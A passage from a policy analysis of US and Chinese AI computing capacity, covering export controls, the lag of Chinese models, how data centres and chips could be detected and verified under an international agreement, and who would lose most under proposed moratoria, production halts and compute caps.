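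But China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and guaranteed it more customers, but some of the growth would have happened anyway. That growth hasn't made China independent. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

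These two readings conflict less than their supporters suggest. Leakage and domestic production explain why China's compute has kept growing, while restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines help explain why it hasn't grown as fast as America's. The disagreement that matters for policy is whether Chinese factories will eventually catch up. The 2026 figures can't settle that, but they suggest it won't happen in the next couple of years unless Huawei finds a lot more memory.

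### What the lag of Chinese models reveals

If compute matters as much as both sides assume, the shortage should have held back Chinese models. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. One of the shorter gaps came more than two years into the controls, when DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. This doesn't fit the prediction that the controls would push China steadily further behind. However, if progress is speeding up, a constant lag in months can mean a widening gap in ability.

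A rough calculation gives an idea of the lag to expect. Suppose that developers in both countries know the same techniques, that the compute used in leading training runs grows fivefold a year, and that better techniques triple the value of each unit of compute every year. These rates are close to estimates that Epoch AI has published for recent years. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a country with less compute trails by

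lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(15)

| American compute compared with Chinese | Expected lag |
| --- | --- |
| 7:1, counting chips by where they are | 9 months |
| 5:1, adding what China rents abroad | 7 months |
| 3:1, if China had kept buying as it did before | 5 months |

The last row is a guess at what would have happened without controls. Nvidia said in 2023 that China had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept about that share of the world's compute and the United States had taken two-thirds, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would have been roughly 3:1. On these assumptions, the controls account for two to four months of the lag. This is only a plausibility check, because it assumes that developers in both countries get the same share of national compute, but it shows why a large difference in chips could produce a fairly small difference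 in release dates.

Some of the lag has causes other than the export controls. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first controls, and no Chinese company had a comparable model at the time. American cloud companies have also spent far more on data centres than Chinese ones, and would probably have done so even if everyone could buy the same chips. China's own limits on H20 and H200 imports have reduced its compute too. Those limits may be partly a response to the controls, but the controls don't explain the whole shortfall in chips.

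Other factors can hide some of the effect that a chip shortage would have on Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models, which lets a follower avoid some of the cost of being first. The Indian Express reports that recent research found numerical "fingerprints" in leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips. If that is right, those models are evidence that the controls leak, and we can learn little from them about how well China could do without the banned chips.

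The lag also measures only the best model, and serving that model to hundreds of millions of people takes much more compute. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and a less lucrative market for business software could explain much of that difference. But a shortage of chips for running models would also reduce revenue, and comparing release dates would not reveal it.

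## Can installed computing capacity be found, counted and watched?

Outside estimates of the compute China can use were 2.8 million H100 equivalents in April 2026 (ChinaTalk) and 4.6 million in October (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*). Part of the difference is six months of growth, but nobody can say how much. That uncertainty is tolerable for a government deciding on export controls, but not for one checking whether a rival has obeyed a limit.

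Outsiders can find very large data centres without the owner's help, but they can't reliably find small ones. Chips already sold are much harder to account for than chips still to be made.

### Why new chips are easier to control

Almost all new AI chips pass through the same few factories. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in quantity. Inspectors at these sites could record each chip as it leaves and follow it to a data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too big and complicated. Inspecting the known factories in China would still need China's consent.

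Even without inspectors, analysts can count new chips fairly well from company accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales converts that revenue into numbers of chips using estimated prices. Epoch compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025.

Chips are harder to trace after they are sold. Nvidia often delivers them to a company that assembles servers and sells those servers to someone else, and some chips end up with smugglers. At the start of an AI agreement, owners would therefore have to declare a huge stock of existing chips, or somebody would have to find them. But if governments controlled all new production, the search would need to succeed only once, because no more chips could reach hidden sites.

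### How much of the stock has a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten took stock of the world's leading AI chips in July 2026, using Epoch AI's data:

| | Millions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.1 | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.4 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | |

Koopmanschap and Barten count compute in "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, because their totals match Epoch AI's estimates in that unit for the end of 2025. The five biggest American owners hold 71% of the total, by Epoch AI's estimate, and about nine-tenths of the traced compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that roughly a million chips would still have no known owner after more research, and they treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

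Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. When Koopmanschap and Barten did their analysis, the data centres that Epoch AI had located housed only 15% of the total. Epoch has since expanded its search, and its *Methodology* for data centres put the share at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Governments could presumably find more, since they can demand sales records and send inspectors.

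The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, estimates that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing chips if they had already agreed to cooperate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the search would rely on customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain. If the estimate is right, the missing 1.5% of a stock of 20.2 million H100e would be about 300,000 H100e, as much as the whole Colossus 1 site.

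### What gives a data centre away

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, usually on the roof or beside the building. It also tends to have rows of backup generators and its own electrical substation. Epoch counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to work out the power supply and the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, it saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

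Outsiders can find and watch large sites in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing at Huawei's big site in Inner Mongolia to October 2023 and the opening of the first building to June 2025, so anyone watching would have had 20 months' warning. Blurred cooling fans in the images showed that the building was running. Epoch estimated that by August 2026 the site had 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for computing. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch's estimate of 286 megawatts for four buildings, one of them not yet running, fell between the capacity of the backup generators (230 megawatts) and that of the substation (304 megawatts).

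The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. The descriptions in this table come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column assumes that H100s run all year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Training operations in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
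| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts but may fail below that. They rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose data-centre classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and they acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites. The method can also fail above 10 megawatts, since Amazon's standard data centres, which can each house tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

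Electricity records could help find AI data centres, which draw a lot of power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses, and the number of candidates grows quickly when the search includes smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt site uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

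A detection limit measured in megawatts slightly favours whoever has the best chips. Epoch AI's *Data centers* figures imply about 1,180 H100e per megawatt at Colossus 2 and about 480 at Horinger. A 10-megawatt site could therefore contain about 11,800 H100e with Colossus 2's American hardware, but only about 4,800 with Horinger's Huawei hardware.

### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

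Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small an amount of compute an agreement could control before its checks stopped working. The agreement would have to keep new chips out of unmonitored sites, find existing chips that nobody is monitoring, and stop monitored sites from breaking the rules. They conclude that, as that amount shrinks, the search for existing chips would fail first.

Inspectors at a monitored site can check every chip, so lowering the limit makes their work more expensive but doesn't fundamentally change it. They can also follow new chips one by one from the factory. But a lower limit makes hidden chips harder to find, because inspectors have to search for smaller sites, which need less cooling, employ fewer people who might talk, and resemble many more buildings.

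The stricter a limit on training compute, the harder it is to verify. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above a fixed number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. At the speed assumed in the table, 100,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁷, and a site that large is difficult to hide. But 100 H100s in a container could reach 10²⁴ in the same time, and nobody could identify the container from above. Verification also gets harder over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, so an agreement would have to keep lowering its limit.

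These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide computing capacity. A government that wanted to hide it could disguise a site or spread its chips among several, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They stress that this range is very uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than hoping to discover secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

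### The first declaration

An agreement would probably start with each party listing its chips and where they are. Inspectors could then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately because it needs access rather than new technology.

A visit to a declared site can't prove there are no others. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining several sources of evidence. Data centres use many specialised components besides chips, so their suppliers' records could reveal an undeclared site. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

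Sales records show what a company bought but not what it still has. If the owner of a million chips says 50,000 have broken, inspectors would need to see the broken ones. This problem grows the longer governments wait to do the first count.

A party that expects an agreement also has a reason to hide chips before it takes effect, because hidden chips give their owner a bigger advantage once everyone else has to switch theirs off. But others may notice a false declaration if they have their own figures, as NATO did when the Bosnian Serbs under-declared their heavy weapons in the 1990s.

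### Which checks work on chips already in use

Many proposals for monitoring AI rely on features that most existing chips don't have.

| Check | Does it work on older chips? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declarations compared with sales records | Yes | Can miss resold or smuggled chips |
| Inspectors and cameras | Yes | Need access to sensitive sites |
| Measuring power use and network traffic | Yes | Hard to tell what the chips are doing |
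| Slowing connections between groups of chips | Yes, with minor changes | Also blocks permitted large training runs |
| Security features on the chip | Only if owners can add them | Owners may tamper with them |
| Verified switch-off | Yes | The owner can't use the chips at all |

Power and network measurements show how hard the chips are working, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone can reliably distinguish permitted work from a training run a government is trying to disguise. Letting inspectors see some of the code would help. Inspectors could also repeat part of the work an operator says it has done and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets.

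Slowing the connections between groups of chips can limit their use in training without anyone having to look at code. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to everything else. The group can still receive questions and send back text, but it can't efficiently take part in a larger training run, which requires chips to keep exchanging huge amounts of data.

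A chip with suitable security features could report its location by answering signals from servers in known places, because the delay would show roughly how far away it was. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test a tamper-resistant monitoring processor in under two years and attach it to existing chips. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten still estimated that the technology for monitoring data centres was one to two years away.

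If none of this gives enough confidence, inspectors can make sure the chips stay switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the most dependable fallback, because the operator can cut power to a whole data centre from one point.

An incumbent with older chips would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections or lose the use of some of its equipment. A newcomer that could still buy chips might get ones with built-in monitoring. If chip production stopped worldwide, nobody would get these monitored chips, so the cruder checks would have to work for as long as the old chips lasted.

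### Who gains from imperfect checks

Large holders are easier to find. The five largest sites in Epoch's database are all in the United States and together have about 4.9 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than the Institute for Progress's estimate of all the compute China can use. Inspectors would know from the start where these sites are, so a limit would affect their owners first.

However, a large holder can hide more compute within the same margin of error. Suppose one party has 10 million H100e, another has 1 million, and each leaves 5% undeclared. The large holder then hides 500,000 H100e and the small one hides 50,000. The table shows what happens if an agreement limits how much declared compute each may keep.

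| Limit on declared compute | Large holder's total | Small holder's total | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10:1 |
| 500,000 each | 1,000,000 | 550,000 | 1.8:1 |
| 100,000 each | 600,000 | 150,000 | 4:1 |
| Everything declared is switched off | 500,000 | 50,000 | 10:1 |

A moderate limit removes most of the large holder's lead, but a very strict one restores it, because hidden chips are then almost all that either side has. At the speed assumed earlier, the large holder's hidden chips could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about two months, while the small holder's would need 19 months.

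This example's weak point is its assumption that both sides can hide the same share. Suppose each keeps its hidden chips in sites of 10,000 H100e, and each site independently has a 5% chance of being discovered in a year. The chance that every site goes unnoticed that year is 77% (0.95⁵) for the small holder's five sites and 8% (0.95⁵⁰) for the large holder's 50. If one discovery is enough to expose the cheating, the large holder may not risk hiding much more than the small one.

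### Are open and closed societies equally visible?

Satellites can photograph sites in Texas and Inner Mongolia equally well, but information from the ground is easier to get in the United States. Local governments there publish building permits, and air-quality permits often list every backup generator. Listed companies report what they spend, and Elon Musk has posted about xAI's sites on X. Rules on publishing permits vary a lot in other countries.

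Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's database in September 2026 were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses the same data, attributes this to what people can verify from open sources rather than to where companies are building. Some information about Chinese sites is public, though. Huawei announced the Horinger site itself, and a local government announcement helped Epoch estimate when the next building there would open.

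Smaller projects can escape even official attention. Bloomberg reported plans for 39 Chinese data centres with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. People familiar with American investigations told Bloomberg they hadn't known about the specific projects in Xinjiang. They also doubted that smugglers could supply so many chips, so some of the projects may have had no restricted chips to find.

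The usual reply is that governments know more than the public does. American intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and observe China by satellite without its permission. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, because both have a strong record in other fields and can reveal many kinds of violation. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes both.

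This probably narrows the gap but does not close it. An engineer who reports a secret data centre takes a much bigger personal risk in China than in the United States, where journalists would also be looking for the story. Surveillance aircraft need access to a country's airspace, and getting electricity records usually requires that country's cooperation.

If the gap remains, it disadvantages the United States, which has the most compute and is the easier of the two to observe. In the earlier example, if the large holder could hide only 2% of its stock and the small holder 20%, each would have 200,000 H100e hidden, and switching off everything else would leave them equal.

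### How much doubt is acceptable?

No check will find every chip, so governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) compares this to the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

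More inspection has a drawback, because inspectors checking for violations might also learn how quickly a country can put its chips to new uses, which data centres do military work, and how a leading company organises its training. Daley worries that a government will restrict access to protect these secrets, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance and gives opponents of the agreement in the rival country a reason to demand even more access. The problem is likely to be worse for the largest holder, which has more sites to open and usually more advanced methods to protect.

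Daley also points out that a country expecting its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring, because early warning would help its rivals respond. A country that is behind may welcome monitoring. The AI Futures Project expects China to agree to joint controls partly because China is currently losing and would be better off with an enforced tie. The United States would have more reason to agree if it doubted its lead would last.

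## Who would lose most from the limits on compute now proposed?

Under every limit now proposed except export controls on China, the United States would give up more compute than China. It would usually also have a smaller relative lead than it otherwise would, because that lead was still growing in 2026. The loss of relative lead would be moderate under a worldwide halt to chip production, larger if only the United States stopped building, and total under a low enough equal cap on holdings. A ceiling on training runs would not reduce the American lead in hardware, but would make it much less useful.

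### How fast each country is adding compute

The comparison starts in mid-2026, the latest date for which Epoch AI estimates national shares. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and growth of 2.6-fold a year would have brought that to about 32 million six months later. The United States, with 72% of the total, would have had about 23 million, and China, with 10%, about 3.2 million, a ratio of 7.2 to 1.

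New supply is more lopsided. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, against 880,000 from Huawei. Google's TPUs and other chips should bring the year's total to around 30 million. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of the year, and would receive about 23 million H100e over the full year at that rate.

China will probably add about 1.7 million chips in 2026. That includes Huawei's 880,000, perhaps 200,000 from smaller Chinese makers, 500,000 smuggled chips if smugglers keep up their 2025 pace, and up to 100,000 H200s that Nvidia sold under licence. On these figures, the United States is adding about 14 times as much as China.

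The smuggling figure is the least reliable. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites an Institute for Progress projection that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and ten times as much with it. Both ratios are above the 7.2:1 estimate of the existing US lead, so by the stock equation, stopping new supplies for everyone would leave the United States with a smaller lead than it would otherwise have. But Astral Codex Ten puts the existing lead at 10:1, and if that is right, heavy smuggling would be just enough to stop the lead from growing.

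The table shows the effect of each rule over two years from mid-2026 if additions stay at their 2026 pace and no chips fail. Amounts are in millions of H100e.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls continue | 69 | 6.6 | 10.5:1 |
| Controls eased, and China buys 3 million more a year | 63 | 12.6 | 5:1 |
| US stops building, and China can't buy the spare chips | 23 | 6.6 | 3.5:1 |
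| US stops building, and China buys a quarter of the spare chips | 23 | 18.1 | 1.3:1 |
| Worldwide halt to chip production | 23 | 3.2 | 7.2:1 |
| Equal cap of 3.2 million on holdings | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1:1 |
| Equal ceiling on training runs only | 69 | 6.6 | 10.5:1 |
| Supervised consolidation, with new chips allowed | 69 | 6.6 | 10.5:1 |

### Continued export controls

How much China loses from the controls depends on what it would otherwise buy. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, says that buying three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. If the chips were diverted from American orders, two years of such sales would cut the American lead from 10.5:1 to 5:1. CNAS (2026) argues that they would be diverted, because chips are scarce and each one exported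 to China leaves one fewer for American companies and allies.

Easing the controls doesn't guarantee this result. After the US agreed to license H200 sales to China in January 2026, Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that the rule would "significantly boost China's AI capabilities". The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. As long as it does so, removing the American controls on the H200 would change little.

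Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for tighter controls and argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping smuggling, the use of data centres abroad, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

Compute alone probably wouldn't produce a lead that long. The rough formula that gave a lag of nine months for a 7:1 ratio gives about 11 months for 11:1. A 12-month lag would require a ratio of 15:1, and a 24-month lag would require 225:1. Most of Anthropic's range therefore depends on something besides the compute ratio. Blocking distillation might add some months. Anthropic also expects a lead in compute to compound, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and use better models to build the next ones.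 That is plausible but still a forecast, and Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories worry that a lack of compute will leave them further behind. One, at a large cloud company, called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic says that claims in China that the controls are futile come mainly from officials and state media. Anthropic is an American company and selected these opinions itself, but they are consistent with Tencent's complaint about the November rule on renting.

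Some critics think the relative gain to the United States doesn't justify the harm the controls cause. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the controls have damaged American and allied chip companies, provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths, and blocked an international agreement on AI safety. It also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI using chips made there. An incumbent can therefore increase its lead and still end up less safe, a risk the table can't show.

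### A halt in the United States alone

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes new laws. Those laws would have to require the government to review AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and let local communities reject new sites. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

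The bill lets existing data centres keep running. But it counts equipment such as server racks as part of a data centre, so its ban on upgrades would probably stop owners from replacing old chips with new ones.

Opponents say the bill would give China the lead. In Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests calling it the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, described such a moratorium as "China First".

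As far as chips are concerned, this would take years. With its stock frozen at 23 million H100e, the United States would still have 3.5 times as much compute as China after two years. How soon China caught up would depend on how fast its additions grew:

- If it kept adding 1.7 million a year, it would take almost 12 years.
- If its additions grew 1.5-fold a year, it would catch up in the fifth year.
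- If they grew 2.5-fold a year, as the world's have, it would catch up in the fourth.

Growth of 1.5-fold looks more realistic than 2.5-fold. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger site will grow from 81,000 H100e to 141,000 by early 2028, which is roughly the lower rate, though it is only one site. Huawei's 2026 output also depends on memory it can't count on getting again. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends use memory that the company stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025. Those chips provide about 330,000 H100e, more than a third of Huawei's output, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of the year.

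The frozen American chips also wouldn't be outdated compared with China's new ones. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

People who favour the moratorium on safety grounds have a good case that America's installed chips would keep it ahead for some time. The lead would probably be much shorter if the United States alone paused AI development, in which case Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Under a halt to building, American companies could go on training new models with the chips they have.

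Two practical problems could shrink the lead faster. One is that many chips have not yet been installed in a data center. If installation takes three months, only about 18 million of America's 23 million H100e were running in mid-2026. The bill would stop work on unfinished sites, which could leave the other five million in storage. The ratio after two years would then be 2.7:1.

The other problem is that China might buy some of the 23 million H100e a year that American data centres would no longer take. With a quarter of them, it would have nearly 80% as much compute as the United States after two years and overtake it in the third. The bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of chips for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. China would presumably fail that test, but so would most American allies, at least at first. American companies therefore couldn't simply build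 in Europe or the Gulf instead. With the export ban, the bill would come close to a worldwide halt on new American chips.

Critics who care about AI safety also object that a pause by one country uses up its lead without stopping anyone else. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* questions what Sanders would do with the extra time. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it would be better built in a country with a free press and researchers working on safety, and that an internationally monitored treaty against superintelligence would be better than a pause by one country. Whether a pause wastes the lead depends largely on whether anyone uses the time to solve a safety problem or negotiate such a treaty. The bill requires new laws before building resumes, but not an agreement with China.

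The essay *America First* questions the assumption that China would continue at the same speed if American companies slowed their releases. If Chinese companies progress mainly by copying from American models, they would slow down too. The essay admits that this is speculation and that nobody has measured how much of each Chinese model comes from American ones. The argument also conflicts with Anthropic's plan, because the better American companies block distillation, the less a slowdown in their own models would hold China back.

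### A worldwide halt to chip production

If every factory stopped making AI chips, the United States would forgo 46 million H100-equivalents (H100e) over two years and China 3.4 million. The ratio of US to Chinese compute would stay at 7.2:1 instead of rising to 10.5:1, so the United States would have less compute and a smaller relative lead than under continued export controls.

The United States would have a larger lead over China in compute if it kept the controls than if it eased them and China's purchases cut the ratio of American to Chinese compute to 5:1. An American official who expects the controls to hold therefore has more reason to oppose a worldwide halt than one who expects them to collapse.

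However, a given ratio of compute would be worth more time after a halt. The earlier formula for China's lag counted on growth in both compute and techniques. If compute stopped growing and better techniques kept tripling its value every year, the lag would be

12 × ln(7.2) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 22 months

instead of nine. By this measure, a worldwide halt would cost the United States part of its lead in chips but more than double its lead in time. The estimate is crude. Companies could keep enlarging their training runs for a while by using more of their existing chips for them, which would shorten the lag. Techniques might also improve more slowly if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, and that would lengthen it.

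The American lead might also grow as chips failed. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. If 10% of American chips and 20% of Chinese ones failed each year, that lead would reach 10:1 after three years.

China could reasonably complain that a halt would make its inferiority permanent, as Pakistan does about fissile material. *America First* mentions that Chinese leaders have publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI. That phrase is too vague to show which limits they would reject, but a freeze at 7:1 is an obvious candidate.

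The complaint is stronger over a decade than over two years. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Epoch doesn't expect Huawei to catch up by 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A short halt would therefore keep China from falling further behind in chips, but a permanent one would take away its chance to catch up.

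Some of the people who would give up the most compute say they would accept a mutual pause. According to the findings of the Sanders bill, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A halt by the United States alone would not meet their condition.

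### Equal ceilings and supervised chips

The United States would lose most from an equal cap on holdings. If nobody could keep more than China's 3.2 million H100e, the United States would have to give up about 20 million, or 86% of its stock, while China would give up nothing. A cap of 10 million would take 13 million from the United States and immediately reduce the ratio of US to Chinese holdings to 3.1:1. China would then need four years at its 2026 pace to reach the cap.

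The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would instead limit training runs and supervise the chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that Yudkowsky co-founded, and their main aim is to prevent superintelligence. The draft has these main terms:

- Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
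- Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100e outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments locate existing chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors at first have continuous physical access to the chips.
- Governments restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would make cheating easier.
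- The United States and China lead the agreement through an executive council, which can admit other countries.

The 16-chip limit makes sense alongside the training limits. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore do a run that requires approval, but would struggle to reach the prohibited level.

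The same arithmetic shows that a national lead in chips would matter little for training, because the United States and China would both have far more compute than the largest permitted run needs. A thousand H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. All the American chips together could in principle do it in under two minutes, and all the Chinese chips in 13 minutes.

Under this draft, the United States would keep its chips and could buy more and run existing models for customers, so its lead in compute would retain some value. But it would give up the right to use those chips to develop better models, and foreign inspectors might learn some of its secrets. It would also share control of the agreement with a country that has about a seventh of its compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and would be costly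 for industry and financial markets.

"Cedes" may be too strong for the first few years. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would exceed the limit. American companies could keep using the much larger models they had already trained, while Chinese companies couldn't legally train new ones of that size. The American lead in models would shrink only as better techniques made small training runs more productive, and the draft also restricts research into those techniques. China might therefore object to this agreement for the same reason as to a production halt, even though the United States would have given up more.

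Countries with no leading models would be further behind than China, with even less chance of catching up. Scher and colleagues say the agreement has to cover them because, if only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They suggest offering these countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return for joining, and imposing sanctions on those that still refuse.

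### Building bans and competition among companies

Local bans on data centres are already appearing in the United States. Denver's mayor announced one in February 2026, which Sanders welcomed in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. By March, lawmakers in at least 11 states had proposed pauses, Keegan reports in *Sen. Sanders and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez introduce data center moratorium bill*. A ban in one city mostly sends builders elsewhere, so it has little effect on competition between large companies, but a national ban would have a much larger effect.

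American air-pollution law shows how a rule that exempts existing plants can protect their owners. Since the 1970s, new power stations have had to meet stricter federal standards than many old ones. This gave owners a reason to keep old plants running longer and to avoid upgrades big enough to bring them under the new standards. Companies building new plants had to pay costs that their established competitors avoided. A moratorium on new data centres would go further, because none could open.

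Under a freeze, the five largest owners would keep the 71% of the world's compute that Epoch AI attributes to them. Those that rent it out could charge more, because demand would keep growing while supply would not. But their combined share had been rising, so the freeze would also stop them from pulling further ahead.

A freeze can hurt a leading company such as OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100e in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If a freeze had begun at the end of 2024, OpenAI would have ended 2025 with less than a quarter of the compute it actually had. It used about half of its 2025 compute to serve roughly a billion users and the rest for research. Under a freeze, every additional user would leave less compute for research, unless OpenAI raised its prices or gave customers a weaker model.

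Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, are interested in owning more, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. A ban on building data centres could leave such a buyer with chips it has nowhere to install. Existing rental contracts would protect both companies for a while, but contracts for unfinished data centres would be worth little.

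Google would have more room to adjust. Google DeepMind probably uses slightly under half of the company's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Google could therefore roughly double DeepMind's compute without new chips by taking capacity from its other businesses and from cloud customers, including Anthropic, though it would lose the revenue they bring in.

A start-up with neither chips nor a rental contract would be in the worst position. It could rent only the computing capacity that others gave up, and would have to bid against OpenAI and Anthropic for it.
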